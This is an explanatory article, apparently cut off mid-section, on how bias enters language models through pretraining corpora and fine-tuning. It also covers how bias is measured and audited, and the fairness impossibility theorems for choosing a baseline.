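# Finding and Removing Bias in the Training Data and Fine-Tuning of AI Models

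## What is embedded bias, and how does a model learn it?

Embedded bias is a systematic slant in an AI model's outputs that comes from the text the model learned from or from the way its developers fine-tuned it afterwards. The models discussed here are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They build an answer one piece at a time, using the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next piece. Their behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters rather than written rules. Training adjusts these parameters until the predictions are good, and patterns in the training text shape them whether or not anyone wanted those patterns. A model may then continue a sentence about a nurse with "she", or score a job application differently when only the name at the top changes. Because the slant is in the parameters, it carries over to every product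 built on the model.

### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and both the data and the people (or machines) who choose them change from one stage to the next. Few companies publish the details, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute.

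Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most computing power. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, across a large training corpus. Olmo 3's corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supply 76% of it, academic documents about 14% and computer code about 7%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04%. People wrote this text for other purposes, so developers mostly choose what to discard. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. They used blocklists to remove spam and adult sites and a language detector to drop pages without English text, then applied further rules and removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion.

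A quality classifier, a small model that scores documents, then ranked the remaining text by its resemblance to a set of good examples, which came mainly from question-and-answer posts and chatbot conversations. High-scoring text could appear in the corpus up to seven times, while low-scoring text could be left out. To choose the balance of topics, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and picked the mixture with the best predicted results on benchmark tasks. That mixture strongly favoured science and software. The calculation did not include how often a group of people appears in the text or how the text portrays them.

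Mid-training is a shorter continuation of pretraining on text that developers pick to strengthen particular skills. Olmo 3's mid-training covered 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic, meaning that other models wrote or rewrote the text. Some of this text came from another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions.

The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, trains it to do so. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as further next-token training on pairs of prompts and responses. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 used about 2.25 million such pairs. The prompts came from open collections, and two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the responses.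 Ettinger and colleagues then applied filters that removed, among other things, incomplete reasoning, excessive repetition and reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values". Few published recipes show so clearly that a developer chose which political content to keep out of a model's training.

Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers adjust the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which compares five open sets of preference pairs, notes that many models are built using such sets. The preferences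 in one set can therefore spread widely.

The source of these tastes varies a good deal. Anthropic uses crowd workers to select preferred answers, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 used no human judges at this stage. The preferred answer always came from a model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one from a much weaker related model with 0.6 billion. This was meant to teach better reasoning, but any other consistent difference between the two models' answers, in tone or opinion, also enters the training signal.

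Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be an ordinary program. Olmo 3, for example, received a score of 1 for a correct mathematical answer and 0 for a wrong one. No such program exists for open-ended conversation, so another language model, Qwen3 32B, gave each reply a score between 0 and 1. These scores depend on what the judge model treats as a good reply, which leaves more room for social bias than the little there is in checking a mathematical answer.

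Frontier commercial models are trained on similar kinds of data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl and the company's own web crawler, licensed datasets, printed works, synthetic text, preference data, and conversations from users who allowed it, but doesn't give the proportions. In post-training, Anthropic chose the model's slant openly, at least in outline, by aiming for the values in its constitution, a written account of how Claude should behave.

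### Why predicting text teaches associations

Pretraining, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning share one exercise. The model assigns probabilities to the next token, and an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. To do this well, a model has to track which words keep company with which. A standard measure of such company is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks applied to word associations in 1990:

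PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ]

Here p(a) is the share of text windows that contain word a, p(b) the share that contain word b, and p(a, b) the share that contain both. If the two words occurred independently, p(a, b) would equal p(a) × p(b), so the ratio would be 1 and the PMI would be 0. A positive PMI means that the words appear together more often than chance would predict. With a base-2 logarithm, the ratio doubles with each additional point of PMI.

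Take an invented corpus of 1,000,000 windows. "Nurse" occurs in 1,000 of them, "she" in 100,000 and "he" in 150,000.

| Word pair | Windows with both | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, she | 300 | 100 | 3 | +1.58 |
| nurse, he | 50 | 150 | 1/3 | −1.58 |

Now suppose that no window contains both pronouns, and that a model must fill in the missing pronoun in a window about a nurse. "She" is right in 300 cases out of 350, or 86%, although it makes up only 40% of the uses of the two pronouns in the corpus. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word. An even split between "she" and "he" gives a loss of 1 bit every time. Giving "she" 86% gives an average loss of 0.59 bits, the lowest possible for any split. Training is therefore working as designed when it produces the slanted prediction, which is more accurate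 for this corpus.

A model learns stereotypes through the same process that teaches it that "Paris" goes with "France". In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) conjecture that stereotypes are frequent word patterns that a model picks up along with the rest of the language. They found a measurable link between model bias and pointwise mutual information (PMI) in the corpus, which measures how much more often words appear together than chance would predict.

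PMI is still a rough guide. It doesn't show why two words occur together. "She" may turn up near "nurse" because most nurses are women, because writers assume so, or because a filter kept one kind of page and dropped another. PMI also ignores meaning, so an article that attacks a stereotype adds to the count much as one that repeats it. And a large model uses the whole context, not one word, so it will normally use "he" for a nurse called David.

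In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found gender bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites this result to support the claim that language models encode such bias. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan reported in *Science* that word meanings learned automatically from ordinary text contain human-like biases.

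### What "bias" can mean

Researchers use the word "bias" loosely. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) gives the common definition, "skew that produces a type of harm", and notes that the literature often leaves the notion vague. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that many studies are not tied to any established definition. Researchers use the word in at least four senses, and evidence of bias in one sense is not automatically evidence of bias in another.

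In its most basic sense, a bias is a consistent statistical lean in a model's outputs, which need not hurt anyone. Yahia and colleagues found that two smaller models in the OLMo 2 family, the predecessor of Olmo 3, strongly favoured particular answer letters on multiple-choice questions, whatever the answers were. This preference is harmless in itself, but it can make a test for social bias misleading. Stereotyped answers appear about equally often under each letter, so a model that keeps picking one letter will look almost free of social bias.

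Most people think of bias as demeaning portrayal. Researchers call this representational harm, and *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines it as referring to someone in a negative, stereotypical, denigrating or unfair way because of their identity. The text itself is harmful, even if it doesn't lead to any decision.

Allocational harm means unequal decisions about who gets a job, a loan or a service. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) divides it into direct discrimination, where people are treated differently because of their group membership, and indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages one group. Uneven quality of service is a closely related problem. For example, Anthropic states that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

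Political lean is a tilt towards one party, ideology or side of a contested question. It fits awkwardly into these categories of harm because researchers designed them with social groups in mind. Anthropic tests for political even-handedness and for stereotypes about groups in separate evaluations. Except for the purely statistical sense, each of these meanings of bias assumes a standard of fair treatment, and people disagree about what that standard should be.

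### Two measuring tools

The stereotype score measures biased associations using pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". For each sentence, the researcher adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens, then divides by the sentence's length so that longer sentences are not at a disadvantage. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher result, and 50% means no overall preference. Yahia and colleagues used 1,677 pairs from the CrowS-Pairs test set and 2,106 from StereoSet.

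The method takes little compute and works on a base model that cannot yet answer questions. But it records only which sentence the model rates as more probable, so a very slight preference for the stereotype counts the same as a thousandfold one. Opposite biases about two groups can also cancel out, giving a score of 50% that wrongly suggests the model is unbiased.

Even a score of 50% is an unreliable baseline for an unbiased model. When Yahia and colleagues tested an untrained OLMo 2 model with random parameters on CrowS-Pairs, it scored 46% overall, 57% on gender and 21% on religion. A model that has seen no text cannot have learned a stereotype, so these differences from 50% must come from the wording of the test sentences and from chance. The change in a model's score during training is therefore more informative than its distance from 50%.

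Scores for single categories can be especially unreliable. CrowS-Pairs has only 65 pairs on disability, which by a standard calculation gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Across ten models trained identically except for their random starting points, scores on physical appearance (72 pairs) ranged over 19 points, compared with 4 for the whole test. Calculating the score also requires access to the model's probabilities, and the score doesn't directly measure what a chatbot will do when somebody asks it for a decision.

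To test for bias in decisions, researchers use the correspondence test, which social scientists have used for at least fifty years to study discrimination by employers and landlords. They change only a person's apparent group and see whether the decision changes. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They swapped names, pronouns and titles, and removed other clues that might contradict them. Models then rated every version from 1 to 5. As a check, the team asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

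The swap keeps qualifications the same in both versions of an application, so they can't explain a difference in ratings. A plain comparison of success rates can't separate bias from real differences between applicants. If women receive higher ratings in the original pool, for example, they may be better qualified.

The test cannot show how a model will behave in other settings. The models in this study, from 2024 or earlier, rated women moderately above men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones, whereas some other studies of the period found gaps in the opposite direction. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that each use needs its own audit. The results are also hard to reconcile with the view in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that unequal allocation is a direct consequence of biased portrayal. A model can score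 as stereotyped on sentence pairs and still favour the stereotyped group when it rates applications, so neither test can replace the other.

A hiring system can also pass a bias test and still be biased. If it deletes names and pronouns before passing applications to the model, it will pass a test that swaps them, because the swap never reaches the model. Yet Gaebler and colleagues found that models could still infer race and gender accurately from the rest of the file, and a model that can infer a person's group can also score that person lower because of it.

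## What should an unbiased model be compared with?

Calling a model biased implies that its outputs lean away from some baseline. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias in general as a systematic, non-random departure from a norm or standard of correctness, according to a review of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A biased coin departs from even odds, and a biased judge departs from impartiality. The reviewer objects that this definition is too broad, because a basketball referee who misapplies a rule equally to both teams systematically departs from the norm but is incompetent rather than biased. In the reviewer's view, being unbiased requires treating relevantly similar cases in relevantly similar ways, which leaves open what counts as relevant.

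Definitions in AI research have a similar gap. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce bias while a model generates text, defines bias as systematic deviation from a reference distribution of "intended, justified, or normatively fair responses". These can differ, since a developer may intend a response that other people think is unfair.

If a chatbot writes many stories about nurses, we can easily count the share of nurses who are women, but someone has to decide what that share should be. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked each of ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for 75 stories about each of 106 occupations, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. They compared the results with US employment figures and with a 2003 study's ratings of how strongly people associate each job with men or women.

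All ten models wrote fewer male characters than either benchmark would predict. The average shortfall against the employment figures ranged from 14 to 29 percentage points. Yet when the researchers ranked the jobs from most male to most female, every model's ranking was closer to the human stereotypes than to the real workforce, although the difference was small for GPT-4o. The models can therefore be criticized both for writing too many women and for following stereotypes about which jobs are women's work.

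### The world as it is

The simplest baseline is the real share of women among nurses. Anyone can check it, and it seems to require no theory of justice. If a user asks what proportion of nurses are men, no other baseline makes sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Benjamin Eva defends a version of this baseline for predictions. He argues that a group's average risk score should mirror the group's real rate, because it would be unfair to give a safer group and a riskier one identical scores.

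It isn't obvious which world a model should match, because real figures differ by country and decade, and the world described in a training corpus is partly fictional. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) cites a study of films from several countries in which women made up 77.8% of nurses, 15.7% of doctors and 5.9% of professors. Overall, the paper found that film and television skewed more male than the associations between jobs and gender that people reported in its survey. The choice of baseline also limits how large a bias can appear. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared characters invented by models with US labour statistics and found women overrepresented among both engineers and nurses. The excess was smaller for nurses because women's real share is already so high that it can't rise much further.

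Even when people agree on the real-world figure, they still have to decide how a model should reflect it. If nine in ten nurses are women, a model that makes every nurse in its stories a woman picks the more likely gender each time, but it never writes about male nurses. To match the real proportions, it would have to make about one nurse in ten a man.

A deeper objection is that accurate output can still demean people. Safiya Noble found that searches for "Black girls" returned mostly pornography, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars consider such results unfair whatever the underlying statistics are. A defender of the factual baseline can reply that the results were irrelevant, since people who type those words have not asked about pornography. That reply works for questions with factual answers, but it does not justify holding a story to labour statistics,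 because someone who asks for a story has not asked for those either.

### The world as it ought to be

Stories, pictures and examples help form people's ideas of who can be a nurse or an engineer. If past exclusion produced today's proportions in these jobs, a model that copies them passes the effects of that exclusion on to the next generation of readers. This is the best argument for comparing a model with a better world than the present one. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes an ongoing dispute of this kind about search results for "CEO". The results could show men, women and other genders equally, or follow the gender mix of chief executives where the user lives.

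But people disagree about the ideal. Somebody who wants every man to be free to become a nurse may not expect half of all nurses to be men. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) warns that a model which consistently favours inclusion and equality may reflect a particular moral outlook, perhaps the professional norms of universities and technology companies. Calling such a model unbiased would turn "one historically situated morality into the neutral baseline". The ideal is also the wrong comparison when a user wants historical accuracy, as Google found in 2024 when its Gemini model made historical soldiers look more diverse than they had been.

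The usual reply is that training a model to reflect the world as it is also involves a moral choice, though a less visible one. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) therefore advises developers who describe a system as biased to write down the ideal behaviour and their reasons for it. Critics can then challenge that specific ideal, which can still be a bad one even if it is clearly stated.

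### Equal treatment of individuals

A model that ranks job applicants can be held to a different standard, which is that two equally qualified people should get the same rating whatever group they belong to. This standard doesn't require a target percentage or a picture of an ideal society, and a single pair of applications can show that a model violates it. Gaebler and colleagues applied it directly when they swapped names on teaching applications. The standard also has wide appeal because it is close to the ordinary idea of discrimination.

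Deciding who is alike is difficult. Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant and accepts a White one with a higher income. The two may differ in a relevant way, or the income gap may be part of what race means in that society. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann make a similar point about a hiring model that never sees anyone's sex but learns to favour mathematics graduates. If schools and families steer men towards mathematics and women away from it, the model has not really ignored sex. Treating people equally when they had unequal starts can also preserve the inequality.

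Fabian Beigang answers that researchers should compare matched pairs, people who are similar in everything except the trait in question. Naftali Weinberger argues that a test can focus on the signals of race or sex, such as a name, even if nobody can cleanly separate race or sex from the rest of a person's life. These replies support using the name-swapping test to show that a name changed the rating, but not to show that the qualifications behind the rating were a fair thing to measure.

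Equal treatment is also little help in deciding the gender of a fictional nurse, because the nurse doesn't exist until the model invents one. It is more useful for judging how the model describes its characters, for instance whether its stories make male and female nurses equally competent.

### Equal outcomes for groups

Regulators often compare results across groups instead. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an impact ratio, which Gaebler and colleagues define as one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50% of women and 35% of men, the ratio for men is 0.7. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a gap as particularly concerning when the ratio is below 0.8, the "four-fifths" level.

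The argument for this baseline is that disadvantages accumulate. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, from Fairness and Machine Learning, points out that whole societies have been organised around race and gender, limiting people's access to work, education, credit and housing all at once. Each decision may look defensible even when together they shut a group out. Comparing outcomes can reveal this even if we don't know how a model works.

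Like any plain comparison of success rates, the ratio doesn't account for real differences there may be between applicants. It also depends on where an employer sets the pass mark. When Gaebler and colleagues counted only GPT-3.5's top rating of 5 as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed at higher rates than White applicants. With a pass mark of 4 the order reversed, and at 3 the rates were nearly equal. Their sample was too small to estimate the gaps precisely.

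A modest defence of the ratio is that it gives warning of possible bias. Local Law 144 uses it this way, since the law does not require employers to act on a gap. A stronger defence holds that unequal qualifications come from earlier injustice and should not decide who gets the job. This defence needs a further argument about how much an employer owes for injustices it did not cause.

### Why the standards conflict

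A dispute over a tool used in American courts showed that some of these standards cannot be met at the same time. The tool, a commercial product called COMPAS, scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both sets of figures were correct, and each side could claim that its standard treated like cases alike.

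Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the result with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Imagine a model that reads job applications and flags people it expects to quit within a year. The terms, calculated separately for each group, are:

- p, the base rate: the share of applicants who really would quit.
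- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged applicants who really would quit.
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of quitters whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of people who would stay but whom the model flags anyway.

The identity follows from counting flags. Correct flags make up a share p × (1−FNR) of the group, and there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the group. Dividing that by 1−p, the share of people who would stay, gives the false positive rate.

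A model could have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for each of two groups of 1,000, with base rates of 50% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would quit | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| All flags | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Would stay | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Flagged workers are equally likely to quit in both groups, and the model flags the same share of quitters in each. But a worker who stays is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B.

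The employer can trade one disparity for another. It could cut group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep the PPV at 0.8, but the model would then miss 80% of group A's quitters. Or it could accept false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups, but then only half of the flags in group B would be correct, compared with 80% in group A.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS using records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Among them, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Equalising false positive rates at the same PPV would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that letting the PPV differ between the groups may sometimes be the better choice.

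In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about three conditions on scores between 0 and 1. Calibration within groups means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 have the property being predicted. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people who lack it. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

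The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of people who would stay and y the average score of those who would quit. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy:

(1−p)x + py = p

For the two groups above, this gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

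Equal outcomes also conflict with calibration when base rates differ, because calibrated scores cannot then have the same average in both groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows more generally that, when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of three standards: equal score distributions, equal error rates, and scores with the same meaning in each group. It also proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, even when base rates are equal, because if the groups' data differ at all, some further criterion will detect the difference. This proof counts every difference as potential unfairness, including ones that nobody would object to, so it limits what a checklist can guarantee but does not show that every model is unfair.

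### Assumptions and proposed escapes

The theorems apply only when base rates differ between groups and stay fixed, and when predictions are sometimes wrong. Chouldechova's version also requires some false positives, because a tool that flags only cases certain to be positive has a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group. Neither result depends on the type of algorithm, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that theirs also covers human decision-makers.

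Applying the theorems to real people also requires assuming that the records measure what matters. Courts want to know who reoffends, but the data show only whom the police caught. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of offenders from one group, the recorded base rates are misleading. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that every method for achieving fairness assumes something about how observed data relate to qualities that nobody can observe directly.

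Several proposed workarounds relax one of the conditions. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) keeps calibration and equalises only one error rate. Its method randomly selects members of the group with the better predictions and replaces their scores with the group average, which is hard to justify to the people selected. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) keeps COMPAS scores calibrated and equalises the error rates of the yes-or-no labels derived from them. Chouldechova's identity implies that a "high-risk" label still corresponds to a different chance of reoffending in each group.

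*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. People respond to incentives, so an institution can adjust its fines or rewards until both groups behave alike, and the impossibility theorems then no longer apply. But the same decision may carry a larger fine for one group than for the other.

Another response is that the conflict matters less in practice than in theory. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (2022) adjusted models' predictions after training and reported that the trade-offs between definitions can be negligible. This is compatible with the theorems, which rule out exact equality but place weaker limits on small gaps. Chouldechova likewise found that a slight difference in PPV permits a wide range of error rates.

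Some critics doubt that the criteria deserve so much attention. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that the theorems mostly reveal conflicts between "various problematic fairness criteria", which often don't match legal or economic ideas of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden accepts only calibration within groups as necessary for fairness, so on his view a model can be fair without meeting the criteria that conflict with it. A developer who adopts either position is still choosing a standard.

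### From predictions to open-ended text

The theorems apply to a language model that screens job applications, as they do to any other predictor. They do not apply to a model that writes stories, because an invented nurse has no true gender for the model to get wrong, so error rates and calibration have no meaning. Targets for stories can still conflict in a simpler way. If most nurses are women, the nurses in a model's stories cannot match the workforce and also be half men.

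Anthis and colleagues argue that general-purpose models face additional problems. A bank can delete gender from a table of loan applications, but ordinary text is full of clues to gender and nationality. Their example is a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Removing "Portugal" would also remove the hint that Alice went to Brazil and spoke the language. Group fairness also requires a definite population, but a chatbot serves many populations and purposes. A correction that suits one task can remove information that another task needs. Two models that are each fair may also be unfair when developers combine them.

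Despite its title, their paper offers an argument rather than a mathematical proof, as they acknowledge. The argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone can certify a chatbot as fair for every use. But a developer may still be able to make the same chatbot fairer at a particular task, such as ranking teachers, and the researchers recommend evaluating each context separately.

### When groups should get different answers

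It is sometimes correct to treat people differently because a difference between them is relevant to the task. Anthis and colleagues give the example of medicine, where sex and pregnancy can be essential to a decision. A model that gave every patient the same advice would pass a naive test of equal treatment but could hurt people. Gender may also matter when a user wants help with an email about a work situation that involves gender.

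The same output can be fair in one use and unfair in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which officials use COMPAS to decide who receives helpful services instead of who stays in prison. A higher false positive rate for Black people would then bring them more help, and the complaint of unfairness would largely disappear. Robert Long argues that fairness may call for different thresholds when a mistake harms one group more than another, as high bail harms a poor defendant more than a rich one.

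Legitimate differences don't justify stereotypes. Neuman notes that different treatment can be either discrimination or necessary accommodation, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which. A model has to tell the two apart case by case, and researchers have begun to test this ability.

### Who chooses the baseline

Developers usually choose the standard, often without saying so. They make this choice through the filters that select text, the instructions to human raters, the model that scores replies and any written principles. Neuman argues that each of these involves political philosophy as well as engineering, because somebody must decide whose judgements count. A model trained on the ratings of a pool of people learns to produce replies that those people approve of, which are not necessarily just. The problem is especially clear in politics, where some researchers doubt that neutrality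 is possible.

The people who choose may also have their own interests. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision-maker's aims, such as profit. Under such a definition, a lender is biased if it turns away profitable customers because of their race, but not if its profitable decisions increase racial inequality. Kasy would judge automated decisions by their effect on people's welfare, within groups as well as between them.

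Developers can choose a fairness criterion more openly. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a child-welfare team whose model predicted whether returning children to their families would succeed. The team knew that the criteria conflicted, and chose equal error rates because these best fitted its own values and those of its stakeholders. It explained its reasons and said that a convincing argument could change its mind. Outsiders can therefore see the choice and challenge it, though this does not prove that the team chose correctly.

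More data cannot settle which comparison is right. A larger corpus could show how many nurses are men in every country, how novels portray them and which stories readers prefer, but not which of these a new story should follow. Surveys of what people want cannot settle it either, since a majority can favour a discriminatory policy. In the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, the conflict between fairness criteria remains even when the decision-maker knows the true probability of the outcome for every type of person in the data. More detailed information about each applicant could reduce that conflict by making predictions more accurate, but this would not help with a story about an invented nurse, where there is no outcome to predict.

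## How is a training corpus audited for bias?

A data audit systematically examines what a training corpus or fine-tuning set contains, and in what proportions. It can show that a corpus holds three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, but whether that is too many depends on the baseline. Nobody can read a whole pretraining corpus (OLMo 2's takes up 22.4 terabytes), so auditors usually draw a sample, label each document with a classifier, look at where the labelled documents come from and what they discuss, and ask people to check some of the labels. Labelling is the weakest step, and in some published audits its errors are large enough to change the conclusions.

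Three audits looked for different things. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) counted left- and right-leaning documents in the training data of three families of open models. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 corpora for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how favourably web pages describe people of different races, nationalities and religions.

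### Drawing a sample

A fair sample gives every document the same chance of selection, which is hard to do when the corpus is too big to load at once. Ceron and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the data. To draw 200,000 documents, the program keeps the first 200,000 it reads. After that, it adds document number i with probability 200,000/i, replacing a random document in the sample. The millionth document has a 20% chance of being added. By the end, every document has had an equal chance of being in the sample, regardless of the corpus's length.

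The team checked the method by drawing two samples from Dolma, OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. Left-leaning documents made up 4.1% of the 100,000-document sample and 4.3% of the 200,000-document sample, and right-leaning documents made up 1.5% and 1.6%. With about 300,000 documents in total, the sampling error in the left-leaning share should be less than a tenth of a percentage point either way, so a bigger sample would add little.

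A sample may contain too little rare text to audit. Deas and colleagues found African American Language in 0.007% of the documents in one corpus, so a sample of 200,000 documents would contain about 14 with it. They therefore ran their classifier over entire corpora where they could, and took 250-gigabyte samples only from four corpora with more than 3 billion documents each.

Document counts also don't measure how much of each kind of text a model is trained on. A long report and a two-line post each count as one document, and developers may repeat some text several times during training, as they did with high-scoring pages for Olmo 3.

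### Labelling the documents

Searching for keywords takes little computation, but it also finds irrelevant uses of a word. "Blind" can describe a person or a date, and "Asian" can describe a visitor or a restaurant. Udagawa and colleagues started with 97 keywords in ten classes, including nationality, religion and disability, then filtered out uses that did not refer to people. They had a large language model, Mixtral, classify 1,000 example sentences for each keyword, and trained a much smaller model to reproduce its classifications. The smaller model needs little enough computation to run on millions of sentences.

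A single word rarely reveals a text's political lean. Ceron and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to label each document as left, neutral or right based on partisan language, policy position and one-sided framing. The neutral label covers both text with no political content and text with no evident lean.

| Dataset | Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
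|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 6,089 | 2,676 | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 7,807 | 3,060 | 2.6 |
| Dolma | OLMo 2 pretraining | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | OLMo 2 mid-training | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| DPO-mix | OLMo 2 preference tuning | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |
| SFT-mix | OLMo 2 supervised fine-tuning | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 2.3 to almost 12. The classifier labelled more than 93% of documents neutral in each pretraining or mid-training sample, and about 98% in the fine-tuning sets. The dataset with the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents also has the least political content.

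### Sources and topics

Some corpora store the web address of each document, so an auditor can see who published it. Blogs supplied much of the political text in OLMo 2's data. Among the 25 largest sources in Dolma, blogs accounted for 17% of right-leaning documents and 12% of left-leaning ones, while prominent news outlets accounted for 7% and 11%, respectively. The Guardian and HuffPost were the main sources of left-leaning text. The online community FreeRepublic and the site Townhall contributed more right-leaning text than established publications such as National Review and The Telegraph.

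The gap was wider in Dolmino, the smaller and more strictly filtered collection. Prominent news outlets supplied 14% of its left-leaning documents and only 1% of its right-leaning ones. Its right-leaning text came almost entirely from blogs, with the rest from sources including Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, both fundamentalist Christian sites. Counting left- and right-leaning documents would not reveal this difference in sources. A model that learns conservative views mainly from such sources may learn a poor version of them, even if the corpus has plenty of conservative text.

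To find out what the documents discuss, Ceron and colleagues turned each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped documents with similar numbers. They then had GPT-5 summarise the main message of up to 300 documents in each of the largest groups. Left- and right-leaning texts often covered the same subjects in different ways. On climate, for example, right-leaning texts stressed economic stability and expressed doubt about rapid regulation, while left-leaning ones stressed urgency and scientific authority. The method is good for finding themes nobody thought to look for, but it relies on another language model to describe the two sides, and that model's summaries may be more favourable to one side than the other.

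### How much could classifier error explain?

Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on 4,434 articles from 94 popular American news sites. Two experts had rated each article on a seven-point scale, and a third person settled disagreements. The classifier agreed with the human label 75% of the time. Its errors were uneven:

| Human label | Articles | Classifier: left | Classifier: neutral | Classifier: right |
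|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,148 | 66% | 32% | 1.4% |
| Neutral | 2,659 | 14.1% | 80% | 5.5% |
| Right | 627 | 5.6% | 28% | 66% |

At these rates, about 65% of the articles labelled left and 72% of those labelled right would actually have that lean, which matches the published accuracy figures.

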